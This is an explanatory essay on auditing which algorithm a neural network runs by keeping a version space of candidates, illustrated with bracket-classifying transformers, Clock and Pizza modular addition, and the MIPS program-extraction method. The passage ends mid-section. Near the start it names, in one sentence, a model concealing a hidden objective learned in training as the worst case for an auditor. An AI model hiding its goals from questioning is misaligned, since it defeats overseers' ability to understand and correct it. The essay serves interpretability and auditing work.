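# Version spaces for auditing which algorithm a neural network runs

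## What the audit asks, and what a version space is

A version space is the set of all hypotheses, from a collection fixed in advance, that agree with the evidence so far. The idea comes from 1970s machine learning. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) described a way to learn a rule from examples by keeping every rule still compatible with them, and discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy.

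Training a neural network adjusts many numbers until its outputs are right, but the people who trained it usually cannot say what algorithm those numbers implement. An auditor could treat this as a version-space problem by listing the algorithms the network might be running (the hypothesis space), crossing off each one that contradicts an observation, looking for tests on which the remaining ones disagree, and reporting whatever is left (the version space). The theory is old and comes from concept learning and program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs. The evidence about networks comes mostly from small ones, and no published audit of a large network seems to have kept a full version space.

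Auditing which algorithm a network runs is useful because several algorithms can pass the same tests. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to label strings of brackets True or False. Two rules fit the training data equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is True if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The million training strings satisfied either both rules or neither, and every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

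The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings like `())(`, where the counts match but the nesting is broken. One cluster of networks labelled nearly all of them True, as the counting rule predicts, while another mostly labelled them False, as the nesting rule predicts. In a small third cluster, the output depended on whether the first bracket was an opening one, which neither rule predicts. The ordinary test scores had not revealed these differences. Wang and Murfet (2026) returned to the same task in *Patterning* and found that they could shift the proportion of networks that learned each rule by reweighting the training data, mainly the strings that were "almost nested" or "almost equal".

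Brackets are a toy example, but an auditor of a deployed model also has to worry about inputs that nobody tried. The worst case is a hidden objective, a goal that the model learned in training and does not disclose when asked.

### What an auditor can observe

A network's *weights* are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes for each input, layer by layer. A *circuit* is a part of the computation graph that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group of attention heads (components that carry information from one position in a text to another) that together pick out the indirect object of a clause. In an *intervention*, the researcher changes an internal value during a run and observes the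 effect on the output.

Black-box evidence comes only from a network's inputs and outputs, while white-box evidence comes from its weights and activations and includes the results of interventions. White-box evidence can indicate how a network behaves on inputs outside the test set. In the bracket networks, Li and colleagues examined attention patterns only on ordinary strings. Some heads singled out the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, and networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the odd strings.

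When the researchers disabled those heads, some turned out to suppress the nesting rule rather than support it. So although the attention pattern was a good predictor, it didn't reliably show which heads carry out the rule.

The results of interventions can also be ambiguous. Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance (changing this component changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the component computes), and note that the same effect can fit several accounts of the role. When researchers disable an attention head, for instance, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. The measured change therefore combines the head's own contribution with this compensation. For an auditor, the result of an intervention is one more observation, and several candidate algorithms may well still fit it.

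### The definition

Write H for the hypothesis space and D for the evidence, a collection of pairs (x, y). The version space is

VS(H, D) = {h in H : h(x) = y for every (x, y) in D}.

In an audit, y is the network's output for x, whether or not it is correct, because a candidate that describes the network has to reproduce its mistakes too. Ordinary concept learning instead uses the correct label for y.

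The obvious way to compute this set is to list every hypothesis and delete the ones that fail. This misses nothing, but it works only when the list is short. Mitchell's later textbook chapter, *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, uses a deliberately tiny problem about which days suit a water sport, and even with only six attributes per day, there are 973 distinct hypotheses.

Mitchell's candidate-elimination algorithm avoids listing every surviving hypothesis by storing only the boundaries of the set. One hypothesis is more general than another if it accepts everything the other accepts and more. The specific boundary S holds the most specific survivors, and the general boundary G holds the most general ones. The survivors are exactly the members of H that lie between some member of S and some member of G, boundaries included. The easy half of the proof shows that any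 hypothesis in this range is consistent with the data. It accepts all the positive examples because it is at least as general as a member of S, and it rejects all the negative ones because it is at least as specific as a member of G.

### A worked example

*Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. A program observes which articles a user reads. Each article has four true-or-false attributes: crime, academic, local and music. The hypotheses are conjunctions of these attributes, such as "crime and not local". Each attribute can appear positively, appear negatively or be absent, which gives 3⁴ = 81 hypotheses, and "reads nothing" brings the total to 82. The same textbook's *Version-Space Learning* derives the boundaries below; the last column is a direct count.

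| Article | Crime | Academic | Local | Music | Read? | S (most specific) | G (most general) | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | | | | reads nothing | reads everything | 82 |
| 1 | yes | no | no | yes | yes | crime, not academic, not local, music | reads everything | 16 |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no | yes | crime, not academic, not local | reads everything | 8 |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no | no | unchanged | "crime"; "not academic" | 6 |
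| 4 | no | no | yes | no | no | unchanged | "crime"; "not academic and not local" | 5 |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | no | yes | crime and not local | "crime" | 2 |

Articles that the user read move S upwards. After article 1, the most cautious hypothesis is that the user reads only articles exactly like it. The user also read article 2, which differs in music, so the hypothesis no longer depends on music.

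Article 3 is the first one the user skipped, so "reads everything" is now false and G must add one condition that article 3 fails. "Music" would exclude article 3, but it would also exclude article 2, which the user read, so only "crime" and "not academic" qualify. Article 4 is neither academic nor about crime, so "crime" already rejects it, but "not academic" wrongly accepts it and needs the extra condition "not local". Article 5 changes both S and G. It is academic and the user read it, so S drops the condition "not academic", and G drops the hypothesis "not academic and not local".

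Two hypotheses remain, "crime" and "crime and not local". They give the same answer for 12 of the 16 possible kinds of article, including 7 that are new to the program, and differ only on the 4 kinds of local crime article.

### One candidate left, several, or none

*Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* points out that when several candidates remain, the learner can classify a new case on which they all agree as confidently as if only one remained. So a useful audit report would give the surviving candidates and the kinds of input on which they disagree. A method that returns a single best guess leaves this information out. For example, the textbook's simpler FIND-S algorithm, which keeps only the most specific consistent hypothesis, would return "crime and not local" here, without showing that "crime" fits equally well.

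A single survivor means the audit has succeeded, provided the true algorithm was in H. For example, an auditor might list only the counting rule and the nesting rule for a bracket network, then test it on `())(`. If the network outputs True, only the counting rule survives. But a network from the third cluster would also output True, because the string starts with an opening bracket, so the auditor could be wrong to stop there.

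One more string, `)(`, exposes the error. The counting rule predicts True, the network outputs False, and the version space is empty.

An empty version space means that H does not contain the right algorithm or that some of the evidence is wrong. The empty set doesn't show which, so the auditor has to repeat the observations or add algorithms to H. An empty result is still useful, because an auditor who merely picked the closer of the two rules would not have discovered the problem.

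Adding "True if the first bracket opens" to the list of candidates does not fix the bracket audit, because the networks in the third cluster do not apply that rule to ordinary strings. If they did, they would get half of the negative ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks have a circuit left over from early in training, which they learned to suppress only on familiar strings. The candidate that fits therefore combines a correct rule on familiar strings with the first-bracket rule on unfamiliar ones, and most people would not think to list it in advance.

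If H contained every possible rule, it would certainly include the true one, but it could not be used to predict any unseen case. In the article example, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to divide the 16 kinds of article into read and unread. Five observations leave 2,048 of them, and for any unseen kind, exactly half of those predict "read". The assumption that the rule is a conjunction made it possible to classify seven unseen kinds of article. An auditor must make some assumption of this kind and should state it along with the result.

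### When the evidence is noisy

The definition is fragile because it removes a hypothesis after a single mismatch. If somebody records article 5 as unread by mistake, "crime" and "crime and not local" are removed, and the three surviving candidates all contain "not academic". This is worse than an empty set because nothing looks wrong until the user reads another academic article about crime, which rules out all three.

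This problem arises even when a network's outputs are recorded perfectly, because real networks follow rules only approximately. A bracket network with 99% accuracy mislabels perhaps one ordinary string in a hundred. The counting and nesting rules agree on ordinary strings, so one such mistake eliminates both, even if the network could reasonably be described as following one of them.

Haym Hirsh's *Incremental Version-Space Merging* dropped the requirement that a version space contain only hypotheses strictly consistent with the data. Each piece of evidence instead gets its own set of acceptable hypotheses, and the learner intersects these sets. The result is the ordinary version space when the evidence is exact, but a doubtful piece of evidence can be given a larger set. Hirsh's *Learning from Data with Bounded Inconsistency* applied this to data in which a small change to the description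 of any bad example would make it a good one, and kept hypotheses that miss some examples by only a small amount.

For the misrecorded article 5, the method accepts any hypothesis that rejects either that article or one differing from it in a single attribute. The true hypothesis, "crime", is kept because it rejects the otherwise identical article that is not about crime. However, the loosened observation eliminates none of the five candidates left after article 4. Tolerating errors makes observations less effective at distinguishing between hypotheses, so the auditor needs more tests.

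Koriche and Quinqueton (2003), in *Robust k-DNF Learning via Inductive Belief Merging*, also object that somebody has to decide which alternatives each doubtful example might stand for, that a poor choice can still leave the set empty, and that the number of version spaces to track can grow exponentially. They propose keeping the hypotheses whose total distance from the examples is smallest. That set is never empty, and it equals the ordinary version space whenever the data are consistent. But an auditor who used it could no longer take an empty set as a sign that the hypothesis space was wrong, and so would want to report the distance as well.

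Hirsh (1994), in *Generalizing Version Spaces*, also used intersection to combine different sorts of information, including ambiguous data and background theories. An auditor could likewise form one set of candidates from black-box tests and another from interventions, each with its own tolerance for error, and intersect the two. This seems well suited to networks, but that is an inference from the concept-learning work, and Hirsh did not test the approach on networks.

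The boundary sets may not work for algorithms. Even for simple conjunctions, G can grow exponentially with the number of examples, and algorithms often have no useful order from specific to general. *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets* (Hirsh et al., 1997) showed that a learner doesn't need boundaries if it can check whether any hypothesis in H fits a given set of data. To find out whether all surviving hypotheses output True on a new string, the learner adds the string to the data with the label False and checks again. If no hypothesis fits, all the surviving ones output True. Program synthesis instead uses version space algebra, which builds large sets of programs by combining sets of smaller programs.

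### Which function, and by which steps

So far "which algorithm" has covered two questions that need separate answers. The first is which function the network computes, meaning what output it gives for each input. The second is what steps it takes to get there. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) makes this distinction in terms that go back to the neuroscientist David Marr: two systems can match at the computational level, by solving the same task, but differ at the algorithmic level, by using different representations or search strategies.

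The nesting rule shows the difference. One program keeps a running count of open brackets and outputs False if the count ever drops below zero or does not end at zero. Another deletes adjacent pairs `()` until none remain, and outputs True if the string is then empty. The two programs are behaviourally equivalent, meaning they give the same output on every string, so no black-box test can remove one and keep the other.

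Trained networks vary in this way too. Li and colleagues found that, among the bracket networks whose heads tracked the nesting condition, 81% had heads whose focus switched depending on whether the last bracket broke the condition, 9% had heads that always attended to the violations, and 8% had both. Wang and Murfet note that, at a finer level still, many different weight settings give the same input-output function. An auditor would not want to count each setting as a separate algorithm.

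To ask about steps, the auditor needs a *mapping*, a rule that says which activations stand for which variable of the candidate, such as a running count. The evidence must then include interventions. If the auditor overwrites the activations that supposedly hold the count, the output should change as it would if the count were changed in the program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) is inclined to accept this kind of correspondence as what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. It acknowledges a common intuition that some networks do not "really" implement some algorithms that can be matched to them, and attributes this to intuitions about what makes a good explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) gives that intuition some support, since it found several algorithms that align causally with the same network.

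The definition of a version space covers both questions, with different choices of h and x. If the auditor is asking which function the network computes, h is an input-output rule and x is an input. If the auditor is asking which steps the network follows, h is an algorithm plus a mapping, and x is an input plus an intervention. The second hypothesis space is much larger because each algorithm can have many mappings. An auditor who only needs to predict what the network will do on new inputs may be able to avoid this larger space, and can treat candidates that behave the same way as one.

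## Writing down the candidate algorithms

An auditor first has to decide which algorithms to put in the hypothesis space. The bracket networks showed the danger of leaving one out, but duplicates also cause problems. If the same algorithm appears twice under different names, no experiment can narrow the list to one of them, so the auditor also has to decide when two entries count as the same algorithm.

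Researchers have argued over both decisions for one small task, modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers, a and b, between 0 and p − 1, and must output the remainder after dividing their sum by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, p is 12 and 10 + 3 gives 1. Many of the experiments use p = 59, which allows 3,481 pairs of inputs, few enough to test every one. The network gives each possible answer c a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest score.

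### Two ways to add on a circle

The first detailed account of how a network does this came from Neel Nanda and colleagues in 2023, who reverse-engineered a small transformer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named that algorithm Clock and described a rival, Pizza. Clock has three steps:

1. Put each number on a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle.
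2. Add the two angles. The network holds coordinates rather than angles, so it has to multiply them, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching rule for the sine.
3. Compare the result with the point for each answer c. The logit is cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Pizza begins with the same circle but works inside it:

1. Put each number on a circle, as in Clock.
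2. Take the midpoint of the two points. Pairs with the same sum all have midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer owns a pair of opposite "slices". The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|.
3. Double the midpoint's angle and compare the result with the point for each answer. The logit is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|cos(w(a+b−c)).

The doubling in Pizza needs no multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Absolute values are easy to compute with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

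On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°. To compute 10 + 3, Clock adds 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or one o'clock. Pizza averages the points (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) to get (0.25, 0.07), which lies at 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30° again. If the network doubles the angle by the absolute-value shortcut, it gets about 27°, which is still closer to one o'clock than to any other hour.

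The answers agree, but the scores behind them do not:

| Sum | Right answer | Clock's score for it | Pizza's score for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Pizza fails in the last row. Ten and four are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, but eleven and five have the same midpoint and a different sum. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get such low scores that a little noise could change the answer. Trained networks reduce the problem by using several circles with different frequencies, since a pair that is opposite on one circle usually isn't on another. Clock networks also use several circles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that combines five, so that only the right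 answer scores well on all of them.

With p = 59 and exact arithmetic, Clock and Pizza both give the right answer for every pair. They are therefore behaviourally equivalent, so an auditor needs at least the logits to tell them apart.

### How Pizza got onto the list

For a short time, Clock was the only candidate. Nanda and colleagues had found circles in the network and supported their account with ablations, experiments that remove parts of a network and measure how much its performance drops. Other work had also reported networks learning familiar algorithms. When Clock is the only candidate, each new circle seems to confirm it.

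In Clock, attention does the multiplication. To see what happens when the network has no easy way to multiply, Zhong and colleagues trained a standard one-layer transformer, Model B, and a version with its attention fixed at a constant value, Model A. Both learned circles, but two observations on Model A contradicted Clock.

Clock and Pizza differ in their gradients, which measure how much a logit changes when the researcher slightly shifts the internal representation of a or b. Clock multiplies the two representations, so the effect of shifting a depends on b, and the two gradients generally differ. Pizza uses only the average of the representations, so shifting either one has the same effect. *Gradient symmetricity* is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients, and it equals 100% when they always point the same way. It was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

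The other observation was the pattern in the table above. Pizza's score for the right answer depends on a − b, and Clock's doesn't. *Distance irrelevance* takes the spread of right-answer scores among pairs with the same difference and divides it by the spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference between the inputs explains almost all the variation. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. (Anyone who consults the paper should know that the opening of its fourth section swaps the labels and calls Model A the Clock. Everywhere else Model A is the Pizza.)

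Zhong and colleagues use the two measures for different purposes, much as a version-space audit would. Symmetric gradients rule out Clock but don't establish Pizza, since other algorithms could also have symmetric gradients. They rely on distance irrelevance as evidence for Pizza.

They then isolated one circle at a time in Model A and compared the resulting logits with each formula. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance on each of three circles, and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula would explain a similar share even for a perfect Pizza network. The two formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, whose average is 2/π and whose square averages 1/2, so a fitted Clock formula explains (2/π)²/(1/2) ≈ 0.81 of the variance in pure Pizza logits. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, got the same 0.81 from artificial logits,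 both when fitting Clock to Pizza logits and when fitting Pizza to Clock logits. A decent fit is therefore weak evidence for one formula unless the rival formula has also been tested.

Model B didn't fit Clock perfectly either. With one circle isolated, the model's scores for the right answer varied with a + b, which the Clock formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the model's final step is imprecise. An auditor who demanded an exact match would have to reject Clock for Model B as well.

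### What a list of two leaves out

The list was still incomplete after Pizza was added. When Zhong and colleagues varied attention strength from Model A's setting to Model B's, networks shifted from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks shifted at a higher attention strength. Some networks near the boundary probably mix the two, with some circles working as Clock and others as Pizza. If the list had only the pure forms, testing them against a mixed network would eliminate every candidate.

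A bigger gap is that most of the trained networks had no clean circles, so the choice between Clock and Pizza applied to only a minority of them. Among the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy, only 34% passed the researchers' test for circular representations, and the figure was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or in more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those algorithms for later study. The test is strict, so some of the networks that failed it may run untidy versions of Clock or Pizza.

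A list of obvious candidates can also omit the algorithm that a larger model runs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. It found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, with the same machinery that it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February. The model represents months on a circle, so the obvious candidate would have been a rotation of that circle, as in Clock.

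An experiment distinguishes the two accounts by copying part of the model's internal state from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt. If the model had rotated a circle of months, totals of 3 and 15 would leave it in the same state, since both mean March, but they produced different numbers. The output matched the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting outputs that were exactly 100 too high, and it was never a month. The model does represent the months in a circle, but it doesn't use that circle to add. As with Model A, finding a circle would not have justified concluding that this much larger network runs the Clock algorithm.

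### When the scores and the steps disagree

Clock and Pizza each have two definitions, one based on internal steps and one based on a logit formula. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the two definitions can disagree. Zhong and colleagues define Pizza by its output pattern, because the circuits they found in real networks were messier than the three steps.

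They trained networks with constant attention, which ought to favour Pizza. (Their scale for attention strength reverses that of Zhong and colleagues, so their 1 is the older paper's 0.) In the network they examined most closely, the Clock formula fitted the logits better than the Pizza formula, explaining 98% of the variance (R² = 0.98) compared with 86% (R² = 0.86).

The ReLU units explain this result. Any ReLU output is half the input plus half its absolute value. When Yip and colleagues kept only the absolute-value half, which doubles the angle in Pizza, the result reversed, with the Pizza formula reaching 0.99 and the Clock formula 0.85. So the network runs Pizza, and then something else corrects the scores. Most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, and this response supplies the correction. Two numbers that are opposite on the main circle fall close together on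 the doubled circle, so the correction is strongest where Pizza is weakest. Across the 151 networks Yip and colleagues trained, the doubled frequency was the second strongest for about 84% of neurons.

An auditor who listed the candidates by logit formula would therefore have kept Clock for this network and discarded Pizza, while one who listed them by internal steps would have kept Pizza and discarded Clock. Pizza plus a correction fits both observations, but nobody had written that candidate down beforehand.

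Yip and colleagues also examined Pizza's third step in more detail and found that the layer doubles the angle by approximating an integral. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle under a curve, and the sum of the rectangles comes within 3% to 5% of the true area. "Pizza by numerical integration" is a more detailed description of Pizza, so listing the two as rivals would count the same algorithm twice.

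Sager and colleagues ran into a related difficulty with p = 31, in networks with two hidden layers and no attention. One test adds Pizza terms to a fitted Clock formula and measures how much the fit improves. The fit improved by 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits, but by at most 0.0012 for the trained networks, about the same as for random noise. Distance irrelevance was also at least 0.97 in every run. These results are good evidence against the Pizza formula in these networks.

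It is less clear that the evidence favours Clock as a sequence of steps. The Clock formula explained only 57% of the variance in the standard network's logits. The rest differed between training runs, so it does not seem to be a second algorithm shared by all the networks. The fitted formula alone still gave the right answer for every held-out pair. But these tests do not show that the network multiplies coordinates as Clock's second step requires.

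### One algorithm or two?

In 2025 two papers by overlapping groups of researchers argued that Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm. Their arguments differ and weaken the earlier result to different extents.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare the networks with the Chinese remainder theorem in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. According to the theorem, if the size of a range is the product of factors that have no common divisor greater than 1, each number in the range can be identified by its remainders for those factors. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A network could use this to break one hard sum into several easy ones. But 59 is prime, so it has no such factors, and the researchers propose that networks use *approximate*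 remainders instead.

Arithmetic with p = 59 shows how this could work. On a circle of frequency 20, an answer that is wrong by 3 gets a Clock score of 0.99, because 20 × 3 = 60 is almost a full turn, while an answer that is wrong by 1 gets −0.53. This circle roughly determines the right answer's remainder on division by 3. A circle of frequency 12 does the same for 5, since 12 × 5 is also 60. Adding the two scores rules out answers that are wrong by 3 or by 5, but an answer that is wrong by 15 still scores 1.81 out of a possible 2. A few more frequencies are enough to single out the right answer. The paper proves that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of p, and its experiments on Clock, Pizza and attention-free networks fit that growth well.

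None of this contradicts Zhong and colleagues. Pizza's extra factor rescales the scores from each circle without changing which answer scores highest, so the remainder scheme fits both Pizza and Clock. McCracken and colleagues agree that it fits both. They call their scheme a template, place it at Marr's computational level, and compare it to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures. Two networks can share the template and still differ in everything that Zhong and colleagues measured.

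Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in the other paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They claim that networks with constant attention and networks with trainable attention use equivalent representations, and that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

The argument starts from the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention. Each neuron's input is close to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ are shifts the neuron has learned. This is a sum of a term for a and a term for b, whereas Clock needs a product. If every neuron has φ = ψ, the whole layer depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice Pizza's midpoint, and the representation is a filled disc. If the shifts are independent, the layer keeps both positions and the representation is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Under these assumptions,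 the thin circle that Clock predicts cannot appear.

The researchers then downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained models. In both the Clock and Pizza models, the cluster of neurons they examined formed a disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

Clock, with the mapping that puts the angle addition in the attention layer, implies something specific about what the next layer receives. Model B was supposed to illustrate Clock, but it doesn't match that prediction, so this candidate should come off the list for Model B. A looser version, in which the network finishes adding the angles somewhere before the output, could stay.

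The evidence that Models A and B do the *same* thing is weaker. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed the 2023 measures on their own networks and found that neither always distinguishes the two kinds of attention, though the measures still differ on average. The statistical distance between the two kinds, which is zero for identical distributions, is about 0.03 for where neurons respond most strongly, but 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.77 for gradient symmetricity. The researchers also report that some neurons in the trainable-attention networks have an extra term that depends on a + b, which suggests that attention does a little of the multiplication it would do in Clock.

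The paper's wider claim of universality also covers the torus, which appears in attention-free networks that read a and b through separate connections. A disc differs topologically from a torus because it has no holes. The paper groups them because the disc is a flattened torus and both kinds of network go on to compute the same map from a torus to a circle. This grouping may be sensible, but it involves choosing which differences to ignore. The two 2025 papers therefore correct the 2023 account of Model B's first steps and otherwise describe the same networks more coarsely.

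### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Every comparison so far has needed a named candidate algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks run the same algorithm without first naming that algorithm. They call this *interpretive equivalence*. Two descriptions are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

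Nobody can list every network that fits a description, so the Congruity method samples some. It makes variants of each of the two networks being compared by altering parts that don't affect the network's behaviour on the task. It takes a variant of the first network and checks whether its activations are closer to those of another variant of the same network or to those of a variant of the second. If both networks run the same algorithm, each outcome should be equally likely, and the score is near 1. If a variant is always closer to other variants of the same network, the score is 0. Closeness means how well a linear formula can convert each set of activations into the other.

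The researchers tested this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting duplicates, and used 100 transformers for each. Pairs of transformers that shared an algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. So the score also reflects that two sorting methods have more in common than a sorting method and a counting method, which a yes-or-no verdict would not show.

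They also tested language models on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models another. Congruity was consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The Pythia models ranged from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so an explanation of a small model might carry over to a large one.

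An auditor could use the method to check the list of candidates by building a network for each one and comparing the audited network with all of them. If it matched none, the auditor would know that the list was incomplete without having to guess the missing algorithm. This is an extrapolation, since Sun and Toneva did not use the method this way.

The researcher still has to choose a level of description, which Sun and Toneva say depends entirely on the alterations allowed when making variants. Almost every network will look unique if only tiny changes are allowed, and all correct networks will look the same if any change that preserves the outputs is allowed. The result also depends on the measure of closeness. A linear formula can flatten a torus into a disc but cannot rebuild the torus from the disc, so a two-way comparison would probably separate the networks that Moisescu-Pareja and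 colleagues grouped together. A high score shows only that two networks match, so someone still has to work out what either of them does.

### Fixing the level before eliminating anything

The size of the hypothesis space depends heavily on the level. Suppose that a network for p = 59 uses four circles, a typical number. There are 29 different frequencies to choose from, because k and 59 − k trace the same circle in opposite directions. A direct count then gives:

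| Level of description | What distinguishes the candidates | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | nothing, since all of them add correctly | 1 |
| Template | nothing, since all of them combine approximate remainders | 1 |
| Logit formula | Clock or Pizza | 2 |
| Mixtures | how many of the four circles use Clock | 5 |
| Mixtures with frequencies | which four frequencies, and Clock or Pizza for each | 380,016 |

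All 380,016 candidates in the last row give the same answers, so the same evidence can leave an audit with one candidate or hundreds of thousands, depending on the row.

What an observation can eliminate also depends on the level. Model A's distance irrelevance of 0.17 eliminates Clock from the third row but eliminates nothing from the second. An auditor who hasn't committed to a row can always keep a favoured candidate by redefining it. For example, Clock could have survived the evidence from Model A if it were redefined as "any method that adds on circles", but only because it would no longer predict anything about the scores. Conversely, an auditor can make any two networks count as different by describing them in enough detail.

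How detailed a candidate's description should be depends on what it is meant to predict. Sager and colleagues kept the architecture and data fixed, changed only the training rule, and got networks that pass the same tests for the Clock formula but spread the work over different numbers of neurons. One kind used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer, and another about 254. They call this a difference of circuit, not of algorithm. The difference doesn't matter for predicting sums, but it does matter for predicting the effects of damage, because the networks that use more neurons are more robust when researchers delete some at random. The networks that use fewer later learn subtraction about twice as fast.

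An auditor who only checks sums can treat Clock and Pizza as one candidate, but one who wants to know which inputs will fail first should list them separately. Pizza gives low scores when the two input numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues reduced Model A to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

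A reasonable rule, which none of these papers states, is to pick the coarsest level at which candidates that count as the same also agree on whatever the audit is meant to predict. Before collecting evidence, the auditor should write down that level, the mapping, and how much mismatch a candidate may show without being eliminated. If the results later force a change of level, the auditor may have to restore eliminated candidates, because the earlier evidence may no longer count against them.

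A list of candidates can also miss algorithms that nobody thought of. The obvious list omitted Pizza, the doubled-frequency correction and Llama's use of ordinary addition, and researchers found each one by studying a network that didn't fit the list. Researchers could instead define the candidates with a small programming language, so that the list includes every program up to a certain length. The language also sets the level of description, because its basic operations are the smallest steps a candidate can have.

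## Extracting a candidate program from a trained network

Researchers found the Clock and Pizza algorithms by studying networks and writing down the algorithm they thought they saw. An auditor can also start from one trained network and convert it into a program automatically. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found rival explanations both by starting with a list of algorithms, which it calls "what-then-where", and by starting with the network, which it calls "where-then-what".

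Automatic extraction can produce an algorithm that nobody would have listed as a candidate. But it usually returns a single program, and an auditor who wants a version space also needs the other programs that fit. Researchers have built extraction methods for recurrent networks, small transformers and single attention heads. All three methods involve several programs at some point and then keep one.

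### From a recurrent network to Python

A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and carries some numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. One function computes the new hidden state from the old one and the current item, and another computes the output from the hidden state. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, presented MIPS, an early method that turns such a network into Python code. It has four steps:

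1. Train a network for the task. MIPS searches for the smallest one that gets a whole batch of 65,536 test samples right.
2. Simplify the weights. Many sets of weights give the same behaviour, so MIPS looks for a set with plenty of zeros and whole numbers.
3. Replace the hidden states with whole numbers or bits. This turns the network into a *finite state machine*, which has a limited number of states and a table saying which state comes next.
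4. Find a short formula that reproduces the table, a task known as *symbolic regression*.

The third step uses an "integer autoencoder". Suppose the hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the values equal 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2, and MIPS can replace them with 1, 2, 4 and 5. The 3 is missing because not every value comes up in training. When the hidden state has several numbers, its values form a slanted grid, and MIPS searches for the grid's directions and spacing.

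In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which MIPS decoded as two bits, one for the output and one for the carry. The program it generated is a ripple-carry adder. It takes the carry and the next digit of each number, outputs 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, and sets the new carry to 1 if at least two of them are. To add 3 and 1, it reads the digits from the right and outputs 0, 0 and 1, giving 100, which is 4 in binary.

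MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples, but missed 13 that MIPS solved. Recurrent networks had learned all 62 tasks perfectly, so MIPS's failures came from the extraction.

Michaud and colleagues describe two main kinds of failure. In some networks, noise put a few wrong integers in the table. A person could still recognize the intended formula, but MIPS required an exact fit and found none, much as one misrecorded article eliminated the true hypothesis in the reading example. Other networks, such as those that find the most common number in a list, stored information in continuous quantities, which a finite table can't capture.

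### What MIPS throws away

To label four clusters with two bits, MIPS tries all 4! = 24 labellings and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. For a table of bits, it also collects several correct formulas and returns the shortest. The carry rule, for instance, could be "at least two of the three bits are 1" or a longer formula that lists the pairs.

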